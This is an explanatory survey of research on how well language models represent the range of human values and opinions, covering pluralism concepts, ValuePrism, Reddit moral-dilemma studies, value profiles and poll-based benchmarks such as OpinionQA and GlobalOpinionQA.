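# Measuring value diversity and perspective coverage in language models

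## What it means for a language model to represent many values and viewpoints

Research on value diversity and perspective coverage examines whether language models' answers reflect the range of values and viewpoints that people hold. A language model is a program that generates text, and assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. People ask these assistants many questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether a city should close more of its streets to cars. A model may give the same position every time, present several positions in one answer, or give a different position on each run. Researchers compare these answers with what people say in surveys, interviews and public debates.

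People take advice from assistants, and a slant in that advice can influence their judgment. Social scientists and market researchers also use models as stand-ins for survey respondents. If the models' answers cover too narrow a range, the results misrepresent public opinion.

### Values, viewpoints and reasonable disagreement

A value is something a person treats as worth pursuing or protecting, such as fairness or loyalty, and it can be a reason for a judgment. A viewpoint, or perspective, is a position on a particular question, usually with reasons for it. Two residents may both want a street closed to cars, one for clean air and the other for children's safety. Two others may both value fairness but disagree about whether the closure is fair to shopkeepers. Counting viewpoints therefore doesn't reliably show how many values are behind them.

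The idea that values can conflict owes much to the twentieth-century philosopher Isaiah Berlin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* describes his value pluralism as the view that there are many genuine values and that they can conflict, as liberty can with equality or mercy with justice, even when people understand both correctly. Berlin contrasted this with monism, the belief that every real question has one true answer and that all the true answers are compatible. He also held that values can be incommensurable, meaning that no common measure establishes in the abstract which of two matters more, and that no value always takes priority. Critics such as Alan Brown reply that people can compare values by what each contributes to human good. If Berlin is right, a model that always resolves conflicts between liberty and equality the same way is favoring one value when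 neither always takes priority.

The American political philosopher John Rawls made a claim about people, whereas Berlin's was about values. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls treated disagreement over religion, morality and the good life as a lasting feature of modern societies. He held that such disagreement arises even when people reason normally under reasonably good conditions, and not only from prejudice, self-interest or bad logic. He called the result reasonable pluralism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* describes this view as influential but much criticized. Someone can accept reasonable pluralism and still believe, contrary to Berlin, that one of the parties is correct.

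The Overton window is the range of policies that the mainstream of a population finds acceptable at a given time. Joseph Overton, an analyst at the Mackinac Center, an American think tank, proposed in the 1990s that an idea's political prospects depend mainly on whether it falls inside that range. A colleague named the window after him after his death. The window shifts over the years, and whether a view falls inside it depends only on public opinion, not on whether the view is true.

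### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Two runs of the same question can differ at an early token, such as "Yes" in one and "No" in the other, and the rest of each answer builds on that token.

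Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the draw. The software divides each score *z* by the temperature *T* before it computes the probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, the first rises to 87%. At 2, the first falls to 51% and the last rises to 19%. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable but doesn't change the order.

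Even at a temperature of 0, where the software always takes the most probable token, a model's answers can differ between runs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the difference to the load on the server. Computers round as they add, so the order of additions slightly affects the result, and that order depends on how many requests the server is processing together. Researchers also cannot always choose the temperature. According to the programming site Real Python, Anthropic's interface rejects any value other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

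Some of the variety in a model's answers is noise, meaning variation caused by wording, option order, chance or mistakes rather than by a difference in views. If a model answers "yes" to a question about car-free streets in 60 runs out of 100, you can't tell from the count alone whether the split reflects a division of opinion among people or just chance.

Training also shapes the probabilities, in two broad phases. Developers first train a base model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, often by having it imitate example answers and then training it on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Anthropic describes it, people rank two or more texts, and training pushes the model toward outputs like the higher-ranked ones.

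### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three of the possible meanings of "representing many viewpoints". The question of whether to expand a car-free area shows how they differ. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field, uses this question with invented figures: 50% of residents want to expand the area broadly, 30% want to expand it with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

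**Overton pluralism** means that one answer presents the whole range of reasonable viewpoints on a question. Here, a good answer would lay out all three positions. Sorensen and colleagues count a viewpoint as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of a population agree with it. They suggest surveying a population, grouping similar answers and setting a minimum level of support. Where to draw the line is disputed. If the standard is too loose, the model creates false balance by presenting a fringe position as equal to a well-supported one. Stating how much support each view has would help.

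**Steerable pluralism** means that the model faithfully reflects a given viewpoint, group or value when told to. If it is told to put access for people with limited mobility first, its answer should follow from that priority, perhaps by supporting broad expansion with exemptions for disabled drivers. A change in the answer is not enough to show faithfulness, since a model can respond to the name of a group with a stereotype of it. Sorensen and colleagues also point out that a developer must decide which viewpoints a model may adopt; hateful ones are the obvious ones to refuse.

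**Distributional pluralism** means that over many samples, the model gives each answer as often as a stated population does. Out of 1,000 runs, about 500 should favor broad expansion, 300 expansion with exemptions and 200 the status quo. Researchers need this property when they use a model to simulate survey respondents. It suits an adviser poorly, because different people would get different advice at random. A model that matches a population perfectly also repeats its harmful opinions as often as the population holds them.

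A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other two, as three imaginary models show:

| Behavior on the car-free question | Overton | Steerable | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always lists all three positions, whatever the instructions | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Picks one position at random in the ratio 50:30:20, whatever the instructions | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Follows any stated priority faithfully, but otherwise always recommends broad expansion | Fail | Pass | Fail |

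Sorensen and colleagues doubt that a single model can always meet all three definitions. The first and last conflict when applied to the same prompt, because an answer that always contains every position cannot also favor broad expansion exactly half the time. A developer could ask for an overview in one prompt and a single resident's opinion in another, but would then have to test each behavior separately.

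### Whose views set the standard

The figures of 50, 30 and 20% describe one particular set of residents. Suburban car owners would give different figures, as would the same city's residents ten years earlier. Any claim that a model is pluralistic therefore needs a human reference, meaning the people whose recorded views serve as the standard. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish references that cover a whole population, those that compare countries or regions, and those that single out subgroups, such as an age band. There is no obvious choice for a general-purpose assistant with users all over the world. Overton pluralism needs a reference as much as the other two kinds of pluralism do, because people have to propose the viewpoints and judge which are defensible.

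The choice can reverse a verdict. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size and a question with two options, A and B. In the first group 80% of people choose A; in the second, 20% do. A model that simulates both groups gets them the wrong way round, choosing A 20% of the time for the first group and 80% for the second. The usual yardstick for such comparisons is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares:

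$$TV(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|$$

The distance runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Across both groups, people choose A at a rate of (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5, and the model does so at a rate of (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5, so the overall distance is 0. Within each group, the distance is ½(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6, which means three fifths of the model's answers would have to change to match the group's. The model matches the population as a whole even though it reverses each group's preference.

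This is mathematically possible, but Wu and Bodhwani do not report a model that behaves this way. Models do make milder errors about groups. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) had models answer as members of six American groups, including Democrats, Republicans and Protestants, and measured how much the simulated groups differed. The base models shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size. The post-trained models roughly doubled them, which is consistent with caricaturing each group.

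Using ever smaller groups does not solve the problem, because each division leaves fewer respondents in each group and makes the human figures less certain. A model may then seem to miss a difference that is only sampling error in the survey. Much of the literature still leaves the human reference vague. Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed, 29 met their requirement of stating both a kind of pluralism and a human reference grounded in data. Only four of those 29 dealt with Overton pluralism, and none of the four set separate standards for different countries or subgroups.

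### Coverage and validity

Once a human reference exists, researchers can score a list of viewpoints against it in two ways. Coverage is the share of the reference's viewpoints that the model's output reaches. Validity is the share of the viewpoints a model produces that people in the reference hold. If *H* is the set of viewpoints in the reference and *M* the set in the model's answer, then

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|H|}, \qquad \text{Validity} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M|}$$

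If the reference is the three positions on car-free streets, a model that presents only two of them has a coverage of 2/3 and a validity of 1. A model that lists all three plus nine positions outside the reference, such as a proposal to ban bicycles, has a coverage of 1 but a validity of only 3/12, or 0.25. An extra viewpoint can raise coverage but never lower it, so a developer who optimized for coverage alone would get a model that lists as many positions as it can generate. Measuring validity as well penalizes the invalid positions such a model would add.

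Both scores depend on deciding when two differently worded passages express the same viewpoint. If the scorer counts paraphrases separately, three versions of "expand broadly" will look like three views. A model's validity score also drops unfairly when the model mentions a viewpoint that people hold but the researchers failed to collect.

Coverage also detects missing answers, which an overall distance can hide. In another invented example from Wu and Bodhwani, people in a group choose among three answers at rates of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while a model predicts 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The total variation distance is only 0.1, the same as for a prediction of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, but the first prediction gives zero probability to an answer that one person in ten chose.

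### What post-training does to the range of answers

Sorensen and colleagues proposed that post-training reduces distributional pluralism because training on preferences favors whichever answer raters like best. A base model, by contrast, scores best in training when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If writers answer a question "yes" seven times in ten, the ideal prediction is 70%. However, a base model mirrors the people who write online, who are a skewed sample of any public.

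Their own 2024 tests, on models that are now old, mostly supported this. They measured the distance between the models' answers and those of people in several countries, where 0 means the two distributions are identical. For Google's Gemma 7B and American respondents, the distance grew from 0.36 before post-training to 0.52 after it. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in records of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. Base models nearly always predicted people's responses better than their post-trained versions did. The average gap is small, but it widened across four generations of the Qwen models, from 0.02 to 0.16 standard deviations.

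Grief-Albert and colleagues distinguish between how a model answers as an individual respondent and how it estimates the distribution of answers, which explains some of the conflicting results in this area. They gave three pairs of base and post-trained models 59 survey questions on economic issues. When the models answered as individual respondents, the base models came closer to the real distribution in every comparison. For the largest pair, the average total variation distance was 0.27 for the base model and 0.43 for the post-trained model. When asked to estimate the percentages instead, the post-trained model in that pair did better, at 0.19 against 0.22. A post-trained model can therefore estimate fairly well how opinion divides and still fail to reproduce that division in its own answers. Measured by total variation distance, the base models beat an even split among the options in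 only 11 of 21 comparisons, although they did much better on a measure that gives credit for near misses.

Raising the temperature did not restore the lost diversity. When Grief-Albert and colleagues ran the post-trained models at a temperature of 1.5, the answers were still 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' answers were, measured by shared word pairs. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open model Olmo 3 through each stage of its training and found that its answers narrowed more in meaning than in wording. In story writing, one version's score for varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for varied content fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so a reader who skims its stories could easily take them for diverse.

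Some of the lost variety is no cause for concern because it comes from models making fewer mistakes. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from the loss of variety among correct answers, which accounted for 38% of the total loss on one programming test and 83% on a test of following instructions. Answers to contested questions cannot be checked this way, so the researchers could not tell whether the remaining contradictions between a model's answers reflected different stances or incoherence.

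Post-training does not have to narrow a model this much. In the Olmo 3 study, versions that went straight to reinforcement learning, without the imitation and preference stages, kept 93% of the base model's variety of meaning, compared with 34 to 38% for the standard versions. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) describes a form of post-training designed to preserve the spread of answers. In 33 comparisons on free-text tasks, models trained this way adapted to examples as well as the base model in 28, better in four and worse in one. It is unknown whether the largest commercial models lose as much variety as the small open ones, because the commercial developers do not release the base versions.

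## Drawing a map of human values: ValuePrism and the moral dilemmas study

To measure how many of the relevant values a model's answer covers, researchers need a list of those values. They can have a language model write the list, extract it from the reasons people give, or take it from a psychological questionnaire. Their choice of source limits which values they can find.

### Values, rights and duties written by GPT-4

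In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to build a dataset called ValuePrism. They started with 1.3 million entries that people had typed into the online demo of Delphi, a system that judges whether actions are right or wrong, and filtered these down to 31,000 situations. For each situation, they prompted GPT-4 to list the values, rights and duties that someone might weigh. They define a right as a claim that someone has against others, and a duty as an obligation. GPT-4 also explained each item in a sentence and labeled its valence, meaning whether it supports the action, opposes it or could do either. ValuePrism has 218,000 items, about seven per situation, including some 4,200 distinct values.

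In one situation, someone drives 50 miles per hour over the speed limit to get their wife to a hospital. GPT-4 produced eight considerations:

| | Supports speeding | Opposes speeding |
|---|---|---|
| Values | The wife's well-being | Safety; respect for the law |
| Rights | The wife's access to healthcare | Other road users' safety |
| Duties | Protecting one's family | Obeying the law; driving responsibly |

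Three items support the action and five oppose it, but the count doesn't determine whether the action is right, because the items have no weights, and respect for the law and the duty to obey it are nearly the same consideration.

Sorensen and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Kaleido, on ValuePrism. It can propose a consideration for a new situation, estimate whether a consideration is relevant, predict its valence and explain the connection. To build a full list, software built around the model generates 100 candidates, drops those with low relevance scores and removes near-duplicates. The scores change with the details of a situation. For example, health is rarely relevant to a kiss, but it becomes relevant and counts against the kiss when one of the people is sick.

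Adding up the valences, each weighted by its relevance, gives an overall leaning for an action *a*:

$$V(a) = \sum_v R(v|a) \times V(v|a)$$

Here *R* is the relevance of a consideration *v*, and the second *V* is its valence. If we count only the three values from the speeding case, and give well-being and safety a relevance of 0.9 each and respect for the law 0.5, then support has 0.9 of a total weight of 2.3, or 39%, and opposition has 61%. A user who thinks the law shouldn't matter in an emergency can set its weight to zero, which makes the split even. On two collections of moral scenarios, Sorensen and colleagues found that a scenario was more likely to be ambiguous or controversial when Kaleido's output was more evenly divided.

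Kaleido's relevance score is a rough guide to what people find relevant. The model was trained to distinguish items GPT-4 had listed for a situation from items taken from other situations, so the score estimates what GPT-4 would have listed. When 18 people judged each of 700 items, the share who found an item relevant correlated with the score at only 0.25 to 0.31, depending on model size.

### The search for missing values

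A list of values written by a model may leave out those the model tends to overlook. Sorensen and colleagues tested for this in several ways, and their evidence is much stronger on validity than on coverage. Crowdworkers checked a tenth of the dataset, and all three workers assigned to an item rated it as good in 91% of cases. When asked to add anything that was missing, the workers made a suggestion only 0.35% of the time.

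That figure is weak evidence that the lists are complete. Someone who has just read seven considerations may find it hard to think of an eighth, and typing one in takes extra effort. The lists could also be missing something that only certain groups would notice, so the researchers recruited 613 people with a wide range of backgrounds to review 100 situations. They found no significant differences between groups in whether people agreed with the items or spotted gaps. But all 613 lived in the United States, and the study could have missed real differences between groups.

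Sorensen and colleagues also checked ValuePrism against an outside standard, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They extracted 41 rights from the declaration and found a match in ValuePrism for all but one. However, GPT-4 had almost certainly seen the declaration in training. A right may also appear among ValuePrism's 49,000 entries for rights but be missing from a situation where it matters.

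Kaleido appeared to improve on GPT-4's coverage. In side-by-side comparisons, people judged the largest version to cover more than GPT-4 in 71% of cases. Its lists were also longer, with 8.3 items to GPT-4's 7.0. A smaller version set to produce about 11 items won 86% of the time, so length probably explains much of the advantage.

### Values taken from people's own reasons

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 on the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole. Users of the forum describe a conflict, such as refusing to pay for a brother's graduate school, and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users reply with a verdict and their reasons. The researchers kept all the verdicts on each post, whereas earlier studies had usually kept only the majority verdict.

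Forum posts are a risky test for a language model because it may have been trained on them and may side with the narrator. Russo and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post as a neutral account, and they discarded every account that the same model still identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, or 32 per dilemma. The rewriting reduced the models' bias toward the narrator. Readers of the neutral versions answered questions about the facts much as readers of the originals did, with 86 to 92% agreement. However, the human judgments were made on the original posts, with their original tone, while the models were given only the neutral versions.

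To find the values, the researchers ran Kaleido on the reasons that people and models gave. It returned 3,783 distinct expressions, many as specific as "emotional well-being of your brother". Software grouped these by meaning into 73 heavily overlapping clusters. GPT-4o-mini then labeled and tidied the clusters, and five people revised the result. Four of the five arrived at the same set of 60 values.

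This map depends more on language models than its source suggests. Kaleido was trained on GPT-4's lists, so a value that GPT-4 left out could be missing from the map too. The distinctions between the 60 values are also debatable. Care, compassion and nurturing are separate entries, as are welfare and well-being, and a comment about looking after a sibling could fall under any of them.

### Where models and people diverge

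Russo and colleagues asked ten models for a verdict and reasons on each dilemma, running each model as many times as there were human judgments of that dilemma. They then compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from people with the share from each model. If 60% of human verdicts and 90% of a model's verdicts are "acceptable", the gap is 30 percentage points. With only two possible verdicts, this gap equals the total variation distance.

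The average gap was about 25 points for the OpenAI models and 28 for Anthropic's Claude models. A "council" that pooled all the models' answers had the smallest gap, at 22. The models' answers were close to people's where more than nine in ten commenters agreed. Where commenters were almost evenly divided, the gap grew to about 34 points for the OpenAI models and 30 for the council, because the models often gave the same verdict each time.

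This pattern is partly arithmetic. If 55% of people find an action acceptable, a model that accepts it every time is off by 45 points even though it agrees with the majority. If 95% accept it, the same model is off by only 5. The growing gap therefore shows that the models don't divide as people do, but it doesn't show that they reason worse about hard cases. A model that accepted every action in exactly half its runs would have a gap of only about 5 points on the most divisive dilemmas. But its average gap would be about 25 points, close to that of the OpenAI models, because the dilemmas are spread almost evenly over the range of consensus.

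It is also unclear whether most of the human verdicts are favorable or critical. The preprint of the study (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports that 63% of the comments are favorable and 27% critical, but the published version reverses these figures.

Models differ from people more clearly in their reasons than in their verdicts. The ten values that models mentioned most made up 81.6% of all their mentions, while people's top ten made up only 35.2% of theirs. Nine values appear on both lists. Autonomy comes first on each, with 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The models thus cite values that people also consider important, but rarely cite others. People raised inclusivity, convenience and communication, among other considerations, more often than the models did.

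Some of the difference could come from measurement error. Forum comments are casual and often sarcastic, while models give their reasons in orderly prose. If Kaleido misclassifies values more often in the comments than in the models' responses, its errors will spread people's mentions over many values and make people look more varied than they are. Such errors would have to be very common to explain a gap this large. The forum is also a narrow sample of people, since its users write in English and, as Russo and colleagues note, probably reflect Western norms.

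### Giving each run different values

The proposed remedy, Dynamic Moral Profiling, varies the values in the prompt. Russo and colleagues first calculated how often people mentioned each of the 60 values overall, a distribution they call *G*₀. They then derived a separate distribution for each topic, such as family or work:

$$G_t \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha G_0)$$

A Dirichlet distribution produces random sets of shares that add up to 1. The number α controls how closely each topic follows the overall pattern. For every run, the software samples a few values from the topic's distribution, gives each a weight and tells the model to judge the dilemma by them. One run might prioritize loyalty and the next privacy. The prompt doesn't include people's votes.

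This method reduced the average gap from the council's 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divisive dilemmas. The 5-point gap is surprisingly low, since two random groups of 32 people from an evenly split population would differ by about 10 points on average. The models' top ten values fell from 81.6% of mentions to 51.3%, still well above the human figure.

The gap of 8 points came from setting α to 10, one of five settings the researchers tried. Setting it to 1 gave a gap of 18 points. When they replaced the 60 values with the six broad categories of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account that includes care, fairness and loyalty, the method brought no improvement. On 300 new dilemmas from the same forum, the gap fell from 24 points to 11, so most of the benefit carried over. The method needs a stock of human reasons to sample from, and nobody has collected one for many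 topics and populations.

People who ask for advice usually see one answer, so variety across runs helps them little. Russo and colleagues therefore also tested a version that merges several value profiles into a single reply. A hundred people each compared merged replies with ordinary ones on five dilemmas. They rated the merged replies as more pluralistic, at 4.46 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale, but preferred them overall in only 51.6% of comparisons. Russo and colleagues report this preference as statistically significant, but in 500 comparisons it is a split of 258 to 242, and chance alone would produce a margin at least that large about half the time.

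### Fixed questionnaires

Psychologists usually measure values with a fixed questionnaire. A widely used one comes from the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose refined theory has 19 values. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) describes these values as a circle in which neighbors share a motivation and distant values tend to conflict. The values fall into four groups: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement (such as power and achievement) and self-transcendence (such as care for others).

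The questionnaire has 57 short descriptions of people, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how similar each person is to them. A respondent's score for a value is their average rating of the descriptions for that value minus their average across all the values. Someone who averages 5.5 on achievement and 4 overall gets +1.5 for achievement. The subtraction corrects for people who give high ratings to everything. The resulting scores give an order of priorities, which ValuePrism lacks.

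A fixed set of values lets researchers compare people and countries, and the large national value surveys depend on this. But a questionnaire can't reveal a value it leaves out, and its scores don't show which values bear on a particular situation. ValuePrism and the 60-value taxonomy are better suited to that. None of these lists gives the positions people take on a question. OvertonBench, a later benchmark, identifies those positions from participants' votes.

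The 2025 preprint by Russo and colleagues names Schwartz's theory among the frameworks whose assumptions may not hold for language models. Schwartz's circle of values describes how human motivations relate to one another, but a model that rates both power and care highly on such a questionnaire may simply be agreeing with each item.

### Do values predict judgments better than demographics?

Researchers who want a model to answer as a particular person often describe that person by age, gender, ethnicity or politics. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, tested whether a short description of the person's values works better. One model reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a profile, such as "Strong belief in individual liberty and autonomy". A second model uses the profile to predict ratings that the first has not seen. Its predictions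 depend strongly on the profile. It gave a 92% probability to the judgment that refusing a vaccine is moral when it had the profile about liberty, and a 94% probability to "immoral" when it had one that put the collective good first.

The researchers measured how much a description reduces the model's surprise at the person's real answer:

$$I = H(Y|X) - H(Y|X, D)$$

*H* is the average surprise at a rating *Y* of an item *X*, and *D* is the description. If a model gives the real answer a probability of 50% without a description, the surprise is 1 bit. If a description raises the probability to 70%, the surprise falls to about 0.51 bits, so the description supplies about 0.49 bits of information.

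Five of the six datasets in the study included demographics, and profiles were more informative than demographics in four of them. Those four covered hate speech, toxic chatbot replies, British political opinions and preferences between chatbot answers, although the last two were small and gave noisy results. The exception was OpinionQA, a set of American opinion polls, where political affiliation is a strong predictor. In the sixth dataset, ValuePrism, the "raters" are values such as honesty, so its results don't concern people.

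The comparison favors profiles because a profile summarizes the person's own ratings on the same task, whereas the demographic description contains no ratings. The ratings themselves predicted best, and on the four large datasets the profiles preserved more than 70% of their information. Many profiles describe tastes, such as a high tolerance for offensive language, rather than values such as fairness or loyalty. The results therefore show that a person's past judgments usually predict new ones better than group membership does, and that a few lines of text can hold most of the useful information, but not that the text identifies the person's real motives.

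When Sorensen and colleagues grouped people by profile, the groups in OpinionQA largely reproduced the divide between liberals and conservatives. In the data on toxic replies, the groups cut across every demographic category. Two groups preserved 60% of the information in that data, and they differed mainly in how sensitive people were to offensive language. A panel balanced by age, gender and ethnicity could miss that difference.

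Poole and Jahanbakhsh avoided the advantage of past ratings by taking the profiles of 152 Americans from Schwartz's questionnaire. They had a model give advice on dilemmas in which two values conflict, then measured the correlation between each person's priorities and the values that a second model found in the advice. When the first model had no information about the person, the correlation was 0.131. It rose only to 0.133 with demographics, but to 0.292 with the full profile and 0.372 with just the most relevant values from the profile. Profiles that put power or achievement first were the hardest to match.

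Readers notice less of a difference than these correlations suggest. When people rated the advice, they gave the values that the prompt targeted 4.62 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.44 in ordinary advice. The study also tested whether advice expresses a person's priorities, which is easier than predicting what the person would decide.

*PLURAL*, the largest recent dataset in this area, doesn't settle whether values or demographics are the better predictor, because its tests concern whole countries. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) took survey answers from 100 people in each of 20 countries and used language models to turn the answers into about 500,000 invented requests for advice, each with one reply that fits the respondent's values and one that doesn't. The conversion preserved much of the variety in the answers. Software could identify which of five countries a respondent came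 from 89% of the time using the survey answers and 78% of the time using the invented replies. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

Training on this material moved a small model closer to the average values of each of the five countries tested, cutting its error by 16% for Japan and 28% for India. Telling the model only which country the user came from cut the error by 1 to 6%, which fits the evidence that demographic labels alone have little effect. However, the trained models were still far more alike than the countries are, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the countries. When Agarwal and colleagues trained the model to imitate the preferred replies instead of learning from pairs of replies, it kept 30%. Both versions learned from the same survey answers, so some of the loss comes from the training method.

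## Comparing model answers with opinion polls: OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Unlike lists of values, opinion polls record which positions people take on a question and how many people take each one. Since 2023, researchers have put poll questions to language models and compared the models' answers with those of human respondents. This comparison mainly tests distributional pluralism, but it also tests steerable pluralism when researchers tell a model to answer as a Democrat or a Russian.

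### From a poll question to a score

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) sets out a method that many studies use. Researchers copy a multiple-choice question from a poll into the prompt, with a letter for each option, and end the prompt where the answer should go. They take the model's next-token probabilities for the letters, leave out the option to refuse, and rescale the rest to add up to 100%. For example, if a model gives A a probability of 30%, B 15% and C 5%, with the other 50% going to tokens that aren't options, the rescaled shares are 60%, 30% and 10%.

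The human shares come from the poll's records. Pollsters give some respondents more weight than others to correct for groups that are too small in the sample. Researchers add up the weights of the respondents who chose each option, either for everyone or for one group, such as people over 65. They measure the distance between the model's shares and the human shares on each question, and average it over all the questions.

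Total variation distance ignores the order of the options, which matters when they run from "a great deal" to "not at all". If everyone answers "a great deal", total variation treats "a fair amount" and "not at all" as equally wrong. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies each share that has to move by the number of steps it moves. For *N* ordered options,

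$$W(P,Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left|\sum_{i \le k}(p_i - q_i)\right|$$

Here "a fair amount" is one step from the human answer and "not at all" is three steps away. The alignment score is 1 − *W*/(*N* − 1), which lies between 0 and 1 because *N* − 1 is the largest possible value of *W*.

A third measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, compares each distribution with the average of the two, *m*:

$$JS(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \log_2\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \log_2\frac{q_k}{m_k}}, \qquad m_k = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_k+q_k)$$

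It also runs from 0 to 1, and it reacts strongly when one distribution includes an option that the other leaves out.

Suppose people choose among three ordered answers at rates of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Three possible predictions score as follows:

| Model's prediction | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.1 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.1 |
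| 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.2 |

Total variation is the same for all three predictions. The Jensen–Shannon distance is about twice as large for the two that leave out the third answer. The Wasserstein distance is larger only for the prediction of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, where a tenth of the answers would have to move two steps. A reader can't tell from any of these numbers alone that a view has vanished, especially after averaging over hundreds of questions. For Wu and Bodhwani, researchers must separately show "support preservation", meaning that the model keeps every answer people give.

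### OpinionQA and American groups

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 15 polls of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. The dataset has 1,498 questions on topics from abortion to automation, with human answers for 60 demographic groups. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now long out of date.

Each of the 60 groups was closer to the American public as a whole than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. OpenAI's base model davinci had an alignment score of 0.772 with very conservative Americans and 0.768 with very liberal ones. The post-trained model text-davinci-003 was further from both groups, especially conservatives, with scores of 0.661 and 0.711. All nine models were a poor match for people over 65 and for widowed people.

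The post-trained model scored badly partly because it typically gave more than 99% of the probability to a single option. For example, it chose approval of President Joe Biden's performance more than 99% of the time. Its answers left out Democrats who disagreed with their party's majority, although it would have appeared to represent Democrats well if only its most likely answers had been recorded.

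A model can also get a high alignment score without capturing any information about people's opinions. If people split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% over four ordered options, a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.83. This may be why ada, one of the smallest of the nine models, had the highest score with all five political groups, from very conservative to very liberal.

Santurkar and colleagues then told the models to answer 500 questions on which groups disagree, as members of 22 different groups. They specified the group in three ways: through an answer to an earlier poll question, a short biography, and an instruction to pretend to be a member. Most models moved somewhat closer to the group's opinions, but usually by a similar amount for every group, so they still matched the same groups worst. The estimate of this gain is generous because the researchers counted whichever of the three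 methods worked best on each question.

### GlobalOpinionQA and national differences

A few months later, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). They collected 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model and defined similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance.

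By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. On some questions, its answers were far from all of theirs. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

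When the prompt asked how someone from a particular country would respond, the model's answers moved toward that country's on average, but they could overshoot on individual questions. About 31% of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave that option 0.8% by default and 73.9% when told to answer as a Russian, so its error on that option grew from 30 percentage points to 43. Its explanation cited traditional Russian family values and Orthodox Christianity. The model also gave only 0.5% to "morally acceptable", which 42% of Russians chose.

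Durmus and colleagues also asked the model the questions in Russian, Chinese and Turkish, but this did not make its answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages. Its answers to the questions in Russian were still closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians.

### Token probabilities, sampled answers and stated percentages

Both studies read the model's opinion from token probabilities. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, showed that other ways of reading it can give very different results. In their first test, the prompt told the model how often a biased coin came up heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated odds. The model came much closer when it wrote out 30 flips in a row or gave the odds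 directly.

The researchers found the same pattern in survey questions. They used 100 questions each from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, plus a new dataset in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. GPT-4's average distance from the human groups depended heavily on the method:

| Method | Total variation |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.550 |
| Token probabilities after adjusting the temperature | 0.273 |
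| A sequence of 30 answers | 0.278 |
| Stated percentages | 0.229 |
| Even split among the options, for comparison | 0.363 |

GPT-4's token probabilities were less accurate than an even split across the options, but its stated percentages were much more accurate. Adjusting the temperature halved the error in the token probabilities, so a large part of that error came from GPT-4 putting too much probability on one or two options. The same adjustment barely helped Llama 3 70B, whose distance fell from 0.495 to 0.469.

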